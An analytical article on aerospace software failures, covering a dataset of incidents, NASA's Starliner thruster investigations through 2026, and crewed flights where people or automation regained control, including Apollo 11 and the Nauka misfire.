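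| 2023 | Hakuto-R lander | Correct altitude reading, rejected as false | Crash | Yes | Yes |

In seven of the eight cases, the software also lacked code to handle the input. The exception is Aries, which barely fits the group. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), an earlier version with 47 incidents, attributes the loss to an erroneous command from a crashing computer.

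Six of the eight sensor problems destroyed at least one vehicle, while three of the nine data errors and two of the six command errors led to the permanent loss of a vehicle or satellite. Sensor problems may do more damage because steering software often acts on a reading immediately, whereas a person may have time to notice and correct a bad command.

**Qantas 72**, an Airbus A330, had three units measuring its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Its flight computers normally averaged the readings from the first two. If one of those two differed sharply from the other units, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report, *In-flight upset* (2011), this method worked very well except when one unit produced false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. That happened in October 2008, and the computers commanded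 the nose down for less than two seconds, which threw unbelted passengers against the ceiling.

Many of the spikes occurred because the faulty unit attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. It flagged many of these values as valid. The other two units worked normally throughout. The ATSB found no other case of this software flaw changing an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours. Peer reviews, simulations and a safety assessment in the early 1990s had all missed the flaw.

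The **Boeing 737 MAX** software relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and had no second source to check it against. When the sensor read too high, the software adjusted the tail to push the nose down unnecessarily. Boeing had not generally told pilots about this behaviour, and they had no training in how to respond. The Qantas 72 software, by contrast, compared three sources but mishandled a rare pattern of errors.

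As the private Japanese lander **Hakuto-R** crossed the rim of a crater in April 2023, the ground dropped away and the measured altitude rose by about 3 kilometres. Mehta explains in *Moon Monday #129* that the laser rangefinder measured the change correctly. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and kept rejecting later readings. According to the lander's operator, ispace (2023), the estimated altitude reached zero while the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The lander continued to descend slowly until its fuel ran out, then fell.

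The filter was meant to protect against a broken sensor. Engadget's *Japan's ispace says Hakuto-R crashed because it got confused by a crater* attributes the error to landing simulations that did not properly represent the terrain along the route. The failure resembles Kalman filter divergence, in that the software rejected good readings because its estimate was wrong.

In June 2025, ispace lost its next lander after a hardware problem with the laser rangefinder. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that the software changes made after the first crash had worked. Trusting the rangefinder might have prevented the first crash, but it would not have helped the second lander, whose rangefinder was faulty.

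### Wrong models of physics

Sensor cases make up four of the nine incidents that Prokop considers impossible to foresee with reasonable effort. Four of the other five came from wrong models of how a vehicle would behave:

- Gemini 3 produced less lift in 1965 than wind-tunnel tests had predicted.
- A Pegasus XL rocket veered off course in 1994. Its autopilot's model greatly underestimated how strongly a sideways airflow over the high wing would roll the vehicle.
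- A Delta III rocket began to roll back and forth four times a second in 1998. Its control software did not correct this unexpected motion, and the steering system used up its hydraulic fluid.
- The launcher for NASA's experimental X-43A aircraft broke up in 2001, after engineers had misjudged its aerodynamics. Poor filtering also made a rapid vibration from the motor look like a slow sideways acceleration.

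The fifth was a Tupolev airliner that landed in a crosswind in 2012. Its software could deploy the thrust reversers only when the landing gear on both sides was compressed, and the right side was not. When the pilots commanded full reverse thrust, the engines pushed the aircraft forward.

All nine incidents happened in the atmosphere. A crew passes through it during launch and entry, when there is little time to intervene. Tests may also miss this kind of error if the simulation contains the same wrong model.

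Prokop's judgement of what was foreseeable is debatable. Prokop classes the 737 MAX failure as unforeseeable, yet engineers know that sensors fail, and the design depended on a single sensor. For Qantas 72, Prokop writes that the designers never considered spikes in the data, but the ATSB describes software that handled isolated spikes well and failed to handle spikes repeated at a particular interval.

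### Selection and coding

The dataset does not include a count of successful flights, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate or to determine which kind of error is most likely to cause an incident when it occurs. It contains eight incidents caused by bad sensor inputs and nine caused by errors in stored data. If the vehicles had experienced 8,000 bad sensor inputs and 900 stored-data errors in total, one bad input in 1,000 would have caused an incident, compared with one data error in 100. Each data error would then have been ten times as likely to cause an incident, even though the two incident counts are almost equal.

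Gorbenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2012), in *A Study of Orbital Carrier Rocket and Spacecraft Failures*, estimate that software faults caused about 1 in 100 space launches to fail between 1960 and 2000. Prause, Gerlich and Gerlich (2024), in *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*, compare several studies that attribute between 3% and 33% of space failures to software, with most estimates near 10%. Unlike Prokop's figures, these estimates compare software failures with all launches or all space failures studied, but they do not show how often a modern crewed spacecraft would fail.

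The selection of incidents probably exaggerates the share of failures that involve wrong output. A watchdog timer can detect a silent computer and switch to another before anything serious happens, and that event would not enter the dataset. If wrong output were six times as likely as silence to cause a serious incident, software that failed equally often in both ways would produce wrong output in 86% of serious incidents, almost exactly the 85% that Prokop found. The 85% is still useful to designers because it describes failures that got past existing protections. The 7% for restarts also understates how often they work, because a restart that quickly fixes a problem leaves no incident to record.

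Publicity also affects which cases are available. An airliner crash produces a long public investigation, while a company may say little about a failed satellite. An early version of the study, from 2022, covered 42 incidents, but Prokop published results only for the 24 that were not proprietary. Prause and colleagues warn that commercial and military secrecy leaves similar gaps in other studies.

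The share of incidents involving wrong output has changed little as the dataset has grown. It was 88% with 24 incidents, 87% with 47 and 85% with 55. The share of unforeseeable incidents fell from 19% to 16% in the final expansion because none of the eight added incidents was unforeseeable.

Other results depend more on individual judgements. According to the paper, a restart would have helped in the 2003 power failure and the 2021 Facebook failure, but Prokop's slides from March 2024 give the opposite answer for both. Using the slides' answers would reduce the share of incidents in which a restart would have helped from 7% to 4%. The 2022 version also counted Amazon's server failure as fixable by a restart. Adding it to the paper's four cases would raise the share to 9%.

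Reclassifying two incidents would also change the ranking of origins. In 2006, a faulty update to the Mars Global Surveyor wrote data to the wrong place in memory. Prokop classes this as a code error, but classes a similar mistake on the Viking 1 lander as a command error. If the Surveyor and Aries incidents were both counted as command errors, that category would have eight incidents and sensor input would have seven.

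The categories overlap as well, since each incident has only one origin. In 2005 NASA's DART spacecraft used up its propellant because its navigation software gave too much weight to its own estimate and too little to measurements. Prokop classes this as a code error, though it also involved a disagreement between a model and a sensor. In at least eight other incidents outside the sensor category, a measurement was wrong, missing or misread:

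- Mariner 1 and the SOHO solar observatory
- the STS-108 engine error and Soyuz TMA-1
- the X-43A launcher and the Tupolev airliner
- Japan's Hitomi telescope and a 2017 Dragon cargo flight

Adding DART and these eight to the sensor category, and removing Aries and the F-22, would bring the category to 15 incidents and raise its share of the total from 15% to 27%. The number of sensor incidents on crewed spacecraft would rise from one to three.

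More recent failures are just as hard to classify. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a NASA panel found inadequate testing of the software that pointed the solar panels on Lunar Trailblazer, a lost Moon probe. Mission managers might have been able to fix the software fault, but the spacecraft also had other problems.

A separate review (NASA, 2026) covered software hazards that engineers had identified in advance. NASA used generative AI to extract them from the records of Orion, its rocket, the planned Gateway station and other programmes. Wrong output from flight computers is first on NASA's list of ten, and lost or corrupted output is fourth. This agrees with Prokop's main finding, but the review gives no counts, and hazard analysts may have drawn on the same well-known accidents. Wrong outputs from navigation units and rotation sensors, caused by software inside those devices, are second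 and third. A flight computer would receive such an error as bad sensor input, even though it began in another unit's code.

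## The Starliner investigations, 2019 to 2026

NASA's published findings on Boeing's Starliner capsule describe how failures developed and how people recovered from them, which incident counts mostly don't show. Thrusters failed on all three of Starliner's flights to orbit, and the findings cover the first and third. Starliner normally flies itself. Its crew module returns to Earth, while its service module, which carries 28 small thrusters for steering and fine manoeuvres, burns up in the atmosphere.

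### A wrong clock in 2019

Starliner first flew in December 2019, with nobody aboard. It timed its early manoeuvres with a clock set from its Atlas V rocket. The rocket sets the correct launch time during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, but a coding error made Starliner read the time before that count began. As NASA explained in its update on the review, the capsule then carried out the wrong manoeuvres after separating from the rocket.

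Starliner missed the time for its burn into orbit, fired its thrusters too much and used much of its propellant. The computers were following their program, so this was erroneous output and not a silent failure. Ten thrusters failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). The capsule never reached the station and landed after two days instead of the planned eight.

Controllers on the ground could send corrections with negligible signal delay, but radio interference made their command link intermittent, so they could not act promptly.

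The clock error led Boeing and NASA to check the software that would control the rest of the flight, which they might not otherwise have done. They found a second error, in the sequence that separates the service module from the crew module and moves it away before re-entry. They corrected the error in time, and the separation worked.

The joint review team listed 61 corrective actions for the two software errors. Boeing had lacked adequate end-to-end tests, which run the software through every phase of flight on emulators that closely imitate the real vehicle. A test that starts with the clock set correctly cannot detect that the capsule will read the wrong time from its rocket. NASA also committed to re-examining every hazard report that relied on software as a safeguard, and to checking which system was the authoritative source for each piece of shared data.

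### The approach on 6 June 2024

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, both former test pilots, launched on Starliner's first crewed flight on 5 June 2024. The thruster trouble began as they neared the station the next day. The table is based on the live log in *Following thruster loss, Starliner arrives at the ISS* (Edwards, 2024). Times are in US Eastern Daylight Time and show when each update was posted, so the events may have happened a few minutes earlier.

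| Time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05 a.m. | Not given | The approach appears normal |
| 11:15 | Not given | Teams are investigating a thruster problem; they plan a test firing, then manual flight |
| 11:25 | 260 m | Starliner is about to enter a scheduled hold |
| 11:38 | Not given | The crew are flying by hand and report that all but one thruster responded to a test |
| 11:44 | Not given | NASA reports that two thrusters work but have readings out of range; two more are still in question |
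| 11:53 | Moving to 200 m | The crew are still flying by hand, without clearance to go closer |
| 12:00 p.m. | Not given | NASA gives up the planned 12:15 docking |
| 12:12 to 12:19 | Moving to 250 m | Teams work to restore automatic flight as the ship backs away |
| 12:36 | Moving to 200 m | The crew have felt thrusters fire in another test |
| 12:45 | Not given | Teams decide to keep one thruster off; the ship is closing at 23 cm per second |
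| 12:50 | 200 m | Starliner enters the "keep-out sphere" around the station |
| 1:03 | 50 m | It has slowed to 5 cm per second |
| 1:16 | 10 m | It holds for better sunlight |
| 1:26 | 10 m | NASA announces that five thrusters malfunctioned and four have recovered |
| 1:31 | 10 m | Houston clears the final approach |
| 1:34 | 0 m | Starliner docks automatically |

Starliner's FDIR software had shut off the five thrusters one by one. According to New Space Economy's summary of NASA's later investigation, the software monitored the pressure in each combustion chamber and shut off a thruster if its pressure fell too far, so that leftover propellant could not build up and detonate.

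The five failed thrusters were among eight that face backwards and push the ship forward. Without them, the ship could not control its motion in all six degrees of freedom. It could no longer move towards the station, and its control of pitch and yaw was weaker, according to the investigation report quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). The ship could not dock until some of the thrusters were working again.

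The flight rules called for a retreat after two thruster failures, but NASA waived them. The investigators later endorsed the waiver because they judged that backing away for another attempt, or heading straight for Earth, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew at greater risk.

### Reconciling Wilmore's account with the report

Wilmore's two public accounts of the approach differ sharply in tone. In July 2024, when he still expected to return in the same capsule, he praised its handling. Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) reports that the crew flew by hand for about an hour on the day of the approach. Wilmore also said the automatic docking had stayed well within its limits of five degrees in attitude and about four inches (10 centimetres) in position.

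After returning to Earth in 2025, he told Ars Technica that the ship could no longer move forward after the fourth thruster failed. Fox News quotes him as doubting at that point that the crew could get home. Williams wondered what would happen if they lost contact with the ground. The two accounts are compatible if the ship flew precisely whenever it had enough thrusters, but the July account alone would mislead readers about the danger.

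Accounts also differ on the number of failed thrusters. Wilmore describes four down when control was lost, while the report released in February 2026 gives the number as five. In Wilmore's fuller account, a reset from the ground restored several thrusters before a fifth failed, and a second reset left only one out of action. Four were therefore down at one moment, though five failed during the approach. According to Boeing's article, five were offline during the manual flight, but that figure may include every thruster that failed at any point.

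R&D World reports that after two thruster failures, one more could have cost Starliner its six-degree-of-freedom control, whereas Wilmore says the ship lost that control at the fourth failure. Both accounts may be right, because flight rules have to be written for the worst possible next failure, and the third thruster to fail may not have been the critical one.

According to Edwards's log, the teams had already planned a manual demonstration, and the crew's turn at the controls happened to coincide with the thruster problem. Some retellings instead say that Wilmore took over because the thrusters were failing. Investigators also found that manual flying did not specifically contribute to the shutdowns (extracts published by SpaceQ, 2026).

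The order of events during the recovery is less clear. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Boeing Starliner spacecraft docks at ISS with NASA astronauts after dramatic approach* reports that Williams ran test firings on four thrusters while Wilmore flew. Central Florida Public Media (2025), drawing on the Ars Technica interview, reports that controllers asked Wilmore to give up control so they could reset the thrusters. NASA's *Boeing’s Crew Flight Test on Starliner Docks to Station* attributes the firings to "mission teams" and describes the crew as piloting at the time. There were at least two rounds of tests. The most likely sequence is that the crew held the ship steady between rounds and gave up control when controllers needed to command the thrusters.

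### Why the thrusters failed together

The thrusters burn a fuel with nitrogen tetroxide, an oxidizer that boils at a fairly low temperature. The investigators identified three probable causes and contributing factors:

- Hot oxidizer partly turned to vapour before reaching the combustion chamber. Vapour is much less dense than liquid, so less oxidizer passed through the valve.
- Teflon seals in the oxidizer valves swelled and bulged into the passage, restricting the flow further.
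- The guidance software demanded many firings, which heated the thrusters and worked the valves.

The thrusters sit in housings called doghouses on the service module. According to New Space Economy, the doghouses are heated by sunlight, the thrusters' own repeated firings, and the larger manoeuvring engines beside them. A spare thruster in the same housing protects the crew against a broken wire or a single stuck valve, but it heats up along with the thruster it is supposed to replace, which made this a common-cause failure.

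Shutting thrusters off may also have increased the load on the rest. If eight thrusters shared the work equally and the guidance software kept commanding the same total thrust, shutting off two would make each of the other six do a third more work. Shutting off four would double the work of each remaining thruster and make it heat up faster. The investigators' list includes the software's firing demands but not such a chain reaction.

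FDIR had correctly detected a drop in thrust, but its response had a weakness. Shutting down a faltering thruster is sensible when plenty of others remain, but a weak thruster may be worth keeping when the ship is about to lose control. A rule that evaluates each thruster separately cannot distinguish between these situations. Controllers made that distinction and, to regain control of the ship, accepted the hazard that FDIR was meant to prevent.

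Four of the five thrusters worked again after they cooled, but the fifth, labelled B1A3, did not. New Space Economy reports that B1A3's valve seemed to open during a later test but the chamber pressure stayed below a tenth of the normal level, probably because the oxidizer line was blocked.

Ground tests had not reproduced this heating. Technicians used active cooling between runs to save time, so the thrusters never became as hot as they would in space, and the tests left out the heat from the neighbouring engines. However, according to The Space Review, tests before the 2019 flight had shown that temperatures could exceed the limits for which Boeing had qualified the thrusters. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. The investigators said this decision mischaracterised the problem's severity.

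### Slow telemetry and wrong diagnoses

Thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed flights. There were ten failures in 2019, and three backward-facing thrusters failed in May 2022. Some of the diagnoses were wrong, and Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, wrote in 2026 that the earlier investigations had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted an anomaly as unexplained.

Poor data made those mistakes easier to make. The computers could command firings as short as 5 milliseconds, but the telemetry recorded chamber pressure at much longer intervals. Even at ten readings a second, for example, 19 out of 20 such firings would fall between readings. New Space Economy reports that the earlier failures were blamed on faulty sensors when the thrusters themselves were losing power.

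The same explanation appeared during the crewed approach. At 11:44 NASA described two thrusters as working but with sensor readings that were out of range, and FOX 5 Atlanta also reported readings slightly beyond normal limits. The later investigation attributed all five shutdowns to the thrusters and their propellant supply. Measuring the ship's acceleration during a long enough test firing could have helped to show whether the thrusters or their sensors were at fault.

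Starliner's telemetry was sampled too slowly to reveal the thruster fault on two uncrewed flights, when Boeing had time to fix it. The slow sampling did more harm then than in 2024, when the thrusters failed for other reasons. The investigators recommended higher sampling rates. They also found that NASA's hands-off contract had limited the agency's knowledge of Starliner's design, which left its engineers less able to challenge a wrong diagnosis.

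### Crew, software and ground during the recovery

Both sides of the argument over human override can cite this approach to the station. Wilmore kept the ship under control for about an hour while others worked on the thrusters, and people overrode an automatic protection that had left the ship unable to dock. But manual control could not restore forward motion, because the hand controller depended on the same thrusters as the autopilot. Wilmore compared the controls to those of an F-18 fighter, in which a computer interprets the pilot's movements and decides how to move the control surfaces. He had never needed to think about how Starliner's computer kept the ship balanced.

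This single case disproves the claims that a trained crew can always take over from failing automation and that software can safely handle every loss of redundancy by itself. It cannot show how often crews or software would succeed. Five thrusters failed and four recovered, but they shared the same heat and the same controllers, so they are closer to one trial than five.

The approach also doesn't establish what would have happened without the crew or without Houston, because nobody repeated it with an empty capsule or with a crew cut off from Earth. Controllers might have recovered the thrusters without Wilmore at the controls, since the autopilot might have held position equally well. The crew might have recovered them without Houston, given the commands and enough data. The thrusters might also have regained most of their thrust just by cooling.

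The evidence is stronger that the crew needed quick help from the ground. Controllers watched the telemetry, talked to the crew and sent commands with almost no delay. Williams's worry about losing contact was reasonable, because intermittent communication had already hampered controllers during Starliner's 2019 flight.

### Deciding how to bring the crew home

Docking gave NASA time to study the problem. Wilmore and Williams had planned to stay about eight days, but Starliner needed its thrusters to hold the correct attitude during the deorbit burn, and nobody could confidently predict how the thrusters would perform.

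In July 2024 engineers at White Sands in New Mexico put a similar thruster through two simulated trips to the station and five simulated returns. It lost thrust much as the thrusters in orbit had, and when the engineers took it apart they found a swollen Teflon seal, according to The Space Review's *Starliner’s uncertain future*.

The behavior of the capsule's own thrusters did not fully fit that explanation. NASA reported that on 27 July teams fired 27 of the 28 thrusters in short bursts while Wilmore and Williams sat inside the docked ship. Thrust was close to normal, and one thruster that had fallen to 80% of its rated thrust was back at 98%. If a permanently swollen seal had caused the whole loss, thrust should have stayed low.

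Engineers suspected that vapour and swelling both contributed, but they did not know how much each did. Vapour disappears when a thruster cools, so using the thrusters more gently on the trip home might be enough to prevent trouble. But damage to a seal could grow with each firing, so even a successful test might use up some of the remaining margin. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, also worried that overheating thrusters and helium leaks could combine. Pressurised helium forces propellant into the thrusters, and seven of the eight helium manifolds (distribution pipes) in the service module leaked during the mission.

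Boeing remained confident that Starliner could carry the crew. Its evidence included about 100,000 computer simulations, a figure it had corrected from one million. But if the simulation model misrepresented a hot seal, every run would contain the same error.

An example with invented numbers shows how a doubtful model can dominate the risk. Suppose engineers are 90% sure of a model that predicts a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the crew. If the model is wrong, the chance is 1 in 20. Then

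P(loss of crew) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.006

The total is about 1 in 170, and 85% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Better knowledge of the thruster or a different vehicle would reduce that part, but more simulations with the same model would not.

NASA could instead launch SpaceX's next Dragon with two empty seats and bring Wilmore and Williams home on it in early 2025. Two other astronauts would lose their places, and the pair would stay on the station for many months. For part of that time, they would have to rely on improvised places in another Dragon if the station had an emergency. To prefer Dragon, NASA needed only to conclude that it could not put a believable upper limit on Starliner's risk, which did not require proving that Starliner was unsafe.

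NASA chose Dragon on 24 August. The investigators' interviews suggest that the organisation made the decision harder than necessary. Some participants felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe. When the model is inadequate, neither side can prove its case, so the burden of proof can determine the decision. Interviewees also described shouting, and optimistic presentations that discouraged dissent. In August 2024, however, members of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had praised the discussions as open. The panel later argued that declaring a mishap promptly after docking would have clarified who had authority over the return.

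### Two gaps in protection on the way home

Starliner left the station without a crew on 6 September 2024 and landed safely in New Mexico about six hours later. During the descent, one thruster on the crew module failed to fire. The crew module's thrusters are separate from the service module's, and the suspected fault is different. According to the leading theory, leftover propellant reacted with carbon dioxide to form carbazic acid, which corrodes steel and could have jammed the valve.

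The failure left one working thruster for that axis of rotation, with no backup. The report states that losing it too "would have resulted in a loss of crew" on a flight with people aboard. Engineers had not predicted this failure despite months of work on the service module, which supports NASA's caution about unknown risks. However, the remaining thruster worked, and a crew would probably have landed safely.

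Starliner was supposed to complete its deorbit burn even after any two failures, but its propulsion system could not. The flaw dated from early in the design, yet engineers found it only shortly before the 2024 launch. According to New Space Economy, NASA granted an exception that let the flight go ahead with tolerance of one failure. It reports that the flaw was missed partly because complicated diagrams were inspected manually. An automated search could have tried every pair of failed components and listed those that would prevent the burn.

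### The mishap classification and Starliner's status

On 19 February 2026 NASA released the 312-page investigation report and classified the 2024 flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, citing the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the financial damage. The category includes the Challenger and Columbia disasters, but it does not measure how close Wilmore and Williams came to dying, since it also covers any unexpected departure from controlled flight and any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage. A NASA research aircraft that landed with its wheels up, hurting nobody, was in the same category.

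The report is more useful for tracing the sequence of failures than for explaining their exact physics. NASA blacked out many details in the sections on the thrusters and helium leaks, partly at Boeing's direction, and said the technical search for root causes was unfinished. Isaacman said no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected those causes and fully qualified the propulsion system.

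Starliner had not flown again by early December 2026. Its next flight will carry cargo but no crew, and *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) describes it as a test of the upgrades made since 2024. The spacecraft is assembled and due to launch in January 2027 (Emily B, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, 2026). Astronauts will not fly on it until 2028 because further safety redesigns could take months or years (Fortune, *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission*, 2026). NASA also plans to certify a new rocket for the capsule (NASA, 2026), but has not decided when Starliner itself will be certified to carry crews (Wall, *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*, 2026).

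## Crewed flights on which people or automation recovered control

Starliner's crew and controllers recovered four thrusters in 2024, but one flight is not enough evidence to judge when people are better able than software to regain control. The table compares seven other cases, ending with Nauka, a Russian module that turned the space station upside down in 2021.

| Case | What was wrong | What the automation did | Who noticed | Who could intervene, and how soon | What ended the danger |
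|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 10, 1969 | Switch in the wrong position | Turned the lander to look for its mother ship | Crew | Crew, in seconds | Manual control |
| Apollo 11, 1969 | Meaningless radar signals | Restarted, kept essential tasks, raised alarms | Crew, from the alarms | Crew or Houston, in seconds | Software dropped minor tasks; Houston said to continue |
| Soyuz TM-5, 1988 | Old docking program | Cut short the burn for home | Crew | Ground, within a day | New software from the ground |
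| Progress and Mir, 1997 | Poor range information | Little; a cosmonaut was steering | Crew, very late | Crew, too late | Crew sealed off the punctured module |
| Soyuz TMA-1, 2003 | Undefined guidance readings | Switched to a ballistic entry | Software | Software, at once | Ballistic entry |
| Soyuz MS-10, 2018 | Faulty separation sensor on a booster | Aborted the launch | Software | Software, in seconds | Automatic abort |
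| Nauka, 2021 | Control system still set for free flight | Fired thrusters while docked | Houston and crew | Moscow, after about 70 minutes | Firing stopped, probably for lack of propellant |

### Apollo 10 and Apollo 11

In May 1969, Tom Stafford and Gene Cernan flew Apollo 10's lander low over the Moon to rehearse the first landing. The lander had a main guidance computer and a simpler backup, the abort guidance system. The crew accidentally switched the backup from holding the lander's attitude to its automatic mode, which turned the lander to search for the command module and made it tumble. Prokop notes that the computer behaved correctly for that switch position. Stafford took full manual control and steadied the lander before it lost the energy it needed to climb away from the Moon.

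Voting computers would not have prevented the tumble, because no computer was faulty. Manual control worked because the crew could see and feel the motion, and their controls bypassed the mode causing it. The crew could also stop the rotation before looking for the cause.

Crews had already corrected slower-developing problems by hand. On Apollo 8, the computer had the wrong orientation for the spacecraft after data was accidentally erased, and the astronauts restored the correct one with a procedure written before the flight. Gemini 5's computer assumed that Earth turns 360 degrees a day instead of 360.98, a difference of about 109 kilometres a day at the equator. The crew rotated the capsule to change its lift and drag but still landed well short.

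On Apollo 11, two months after Apollo 10, the right response was to let the automation continue. During the descent to the Moon, the computer displayed alarms 1202 and 1201, which meant that it had no room for new tasks. An electrical mismatch was making the rendezvous radar send the computer meaningless signals, and counting them took roughly 15% of its time. The programmers had prepared for overloads, so the computer restarted almost instantly, dropped less urgent work and resumed guiding the lander.

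During the Apollo 11 landing, Neil Armstrong asked Houston what a computer alarm meant. Jack Garman, an engineer in Houston, had a handwritten list of alarm codes because controllers had recently aborted a simulated landing over a similar alarm when they should have continued. Garman and the guidance officer, Steve Bales, judged that the landing could continue unless the alarms became continuous. Their answer reached the crew in about half a minute. Armstrong later took over the steering to avoid a crater full of boulders, while the computer still controlled the engine's thrust.

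The Apollo 11 alarms were genuine, but the crew could not tell from the number on the display whether to abort. The restarts succeeded because the software had saved the data it needed to continue guiding the lander. Prokop's dataset does not include Apollo 11, so it leaves out at least one successful restart.

### Failed burns on Soyuz TM-5

Vladimir Lyakhov and Abdul Ahad Mohmand left the Mir space station in September 1988. Their Soyuz engine shut down before finishing the burn to bring them home, and a second attempt also failed. According to Prokop, ground teams found that the computer was running a program from a docking with Mir several months earlier. They sent up new software, and the crew landed safely after an extra day in orbit.

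Lyakhov had tried to save the second attempt by restarting the engine manually, but the computer shut it down again after about a minute because the faulty program still controlled the engine.

Ground controllers succeeded because the spacecraft was in a stable orbit and they had time to find the error. That time was limited because the crew had already discarded the compartment that held their toilet, most of their supplies and the docking equipment they needed to return to Mir.

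### The Progress collision with Mir

In June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards Mir by remote control when it hit the station. Controllers had switched off the radar that normally measured range and speed, because they suspected it had spoiled the camera picture during an earlier attempt. Tsibliyev had to judge the distance mainly from the station's apparent size on a screen, where it was hard to see against the clouds below. His crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, looked for the ship through the windows to measure its range with a handheld laser, but found it too late.

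Apparent size is a poor guide to speed at long range. A station 30 metres wide spans about 1.7 degrees from a kilometre away and 1.9 degrees from 900 metres. A pilot would have to notice a change of 0.2 degrees to see that the ship had moved 100 metres closer.

Tsibliyev braked, but the ship struck at about 3 metres a second and punctured the Spektr module. At that speed, a ship covers its last 20 metres in less than 7 seconds, far less time than the ATV's crews had. The crew cut the cables running through Spektr's hatch and sealed off the module. This saved the air in the rest of the station, but the station lost much of its power.

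The collision also left Mir turning. Foale estimated the rotation by holding up a thumb at a window and timing the movement of the stars behind it, which gave controllers the measurement they needed to fire the station's engines against the rotation. People contributed to both the accident and the recovery. Tsibliyev had working controls during the approach but lacked the information to use them safely.

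### Automatic protection on two Soyuz flights

Soyuz TMA-1 was bringing Nikolai Budarin, Ken Bowersox and Don Pettit home from the space station in May 2003 when part of its guidance system produced undefined readings for yaw, the ship's left-right rotation. Higher-level software stopped using the guidance system and began a ballistic entry. The crew experienced stronger deceleration than on a normal return and landed about 400 kilometres short. Their radio antennas had burned off, so they could not contact anyone until they were on the ground with handheld radios.

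Engineers could not reproduce the fault, though they believed a small timing problem had caused it. Nobody knows whether the normal guidance would have recovered if the software had left it in control. Even so, switching to a ballistic entry was a sensible response to doubtful data, because a needless ballistic entry means a rough descent and a wait for rescue, while steering the capsule wrongly could kill everyone aboard.

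The crew of Soyuz MS-10, Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague, had much less time. About two minutes after launch in October 2018, the rocket's four side boosters were due to separate. A contact sensor on one of them should have opened a vent to push the booster's nose away from the core. Workers had bent the sensor's pin during assembly, so the vent did not open and the booster struck the core.

The launch vehicle's automation detected the failure and started the abort within seconds. Rocket motors on the protective shroud pulled the capsule away, and both men landed safely.

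The rocket was already breaking up, so people could not have been relied on to detect the failure, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. The abort system did not depend on the sensor that had failed. If an abort had required a signal that the booster had separated badly, one bent pin could have both caused the accident and disabled the escape.

### How Nauka turned the space station

Nauka is a laboratory module of about 20 tonnes with its own engines. It docked automatically at 9:29 a.m. US Eastern Daylight Time on 29 July 2021, on the Earth-facing side of Zvezda, a Russian module whose thrusters help control the station. Seven people were aboard the station. *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* (2021) reports that two of them, Oleg Novitsky and Pyotr Dubrov, were in Zvezda preparing to open Nauka's hatch when Nauka's thrusters began to fire.

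SpaceNews reports that the firing started at about 12:34 p.m. and that attitude control was lost at 12:42. NASA (2021) reported that controllers noticed the firing at 12:45, but Zebulon Scoville, the flight director in Houston, remembers warnings appearing at 12:34. In a *New York Times* interview republished by the NZ Herald, Scoville described taking over the console from a colleague just as the warning board lit up.

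Two messages indicated that the station was losing attitude control. Scoville first wondered whether they were false, then looked at the video monitors and saw ice and thruster firings outside. The video was good evidence because it did not depend on the software that had produced the messages.

Controllers in Moscow had less information. *Space Station Incident Demands Independent Investigation* (Oberg, 2021) explains that the station was outside the range of Russian ground stations and that Russia had no adequate network of relay satellites. Nobody knew that Nauka was firing its thrusters until NASA detected the station's changing orientation. The article is an opinion piece by Oberg, who worked in NASA's mission control for more than 20 years.

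Russian officials gave several explanations for the firing. Vladimir Solovyov, flight director for the station's Russian segment, said that a command to withdraw from the station was mistakenly executed because of a brief software failure. *Russia blames space station lab incident on software failure* (Litvinova, 2021) also quotes Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, who said that people had relaxed after the docking and suggested that an operator may have overlooked that the control system was still active.

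According to Courthouse News, Sergei Krikalev, who directed Roscosmos's crewed programmes, said the control system had operated as if the Nauka module had not yet docked. Thomas Pesquet, an astronaut aboard the station, gave a similar explanation in *Tour Russia's new Nauka space station module with these astronaut home movies* (2021).

According to all these accounts, Nauka was behaving as a free-flying spacecraft while attached to the station. They do not establish whether a programming error or a missed procedure left it in that state. Prokop classifies the incident as a code error and quotes Solovyov's statement. If Rogozin was right, it could equally be classified as an operator error.

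### What the crew, Houston and Moscow could command

Four gyroscopes normally hold the station steady without using propellant. Nauka's thrusters overpowered them, so the station needed other thrusters to counteract Nauka's. The table shows how the ability to respond was divided.

| Who | Could do | Could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Lock the radiators; leave in a Soyuz or Dragon capsule | Switch off Nauka's thrusters |
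| Houston | Stow and lock the solar arrays; request extra antennas | Command Nauka |
| Moscow | Use the thrusters on Zvezda and a Progress cargo ship | Command Nauka until it passed over a Russian ground station |

Anyone trying to stop Nauka faced a wait of about 70 minutes for the next suitable pass, even though a radio signal reaches low Earth orbit in a fraction of a second. No command link through the station existed yet because Nauka had just docked, according to Scoville's explanation in SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021).

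Houston handed attitude control to Moscow, and Zvezda's thrusters began firing against Nauka's. They had too little leverage. A thruster's turning effect, or torque, is

torque = force × lever arm

where the lever arm is the distance between the line of thrust and the station's centre of mass. The same thruster has twice the turning effect if that distance doubles. Nauka stuck out from the station and had the longer lever arm, which led Scoville to say that the station had brought "a knife to a gun fight". Controllers then switched to the Progress ship docked on the opposite side, whose thrusters had more force and leverage.

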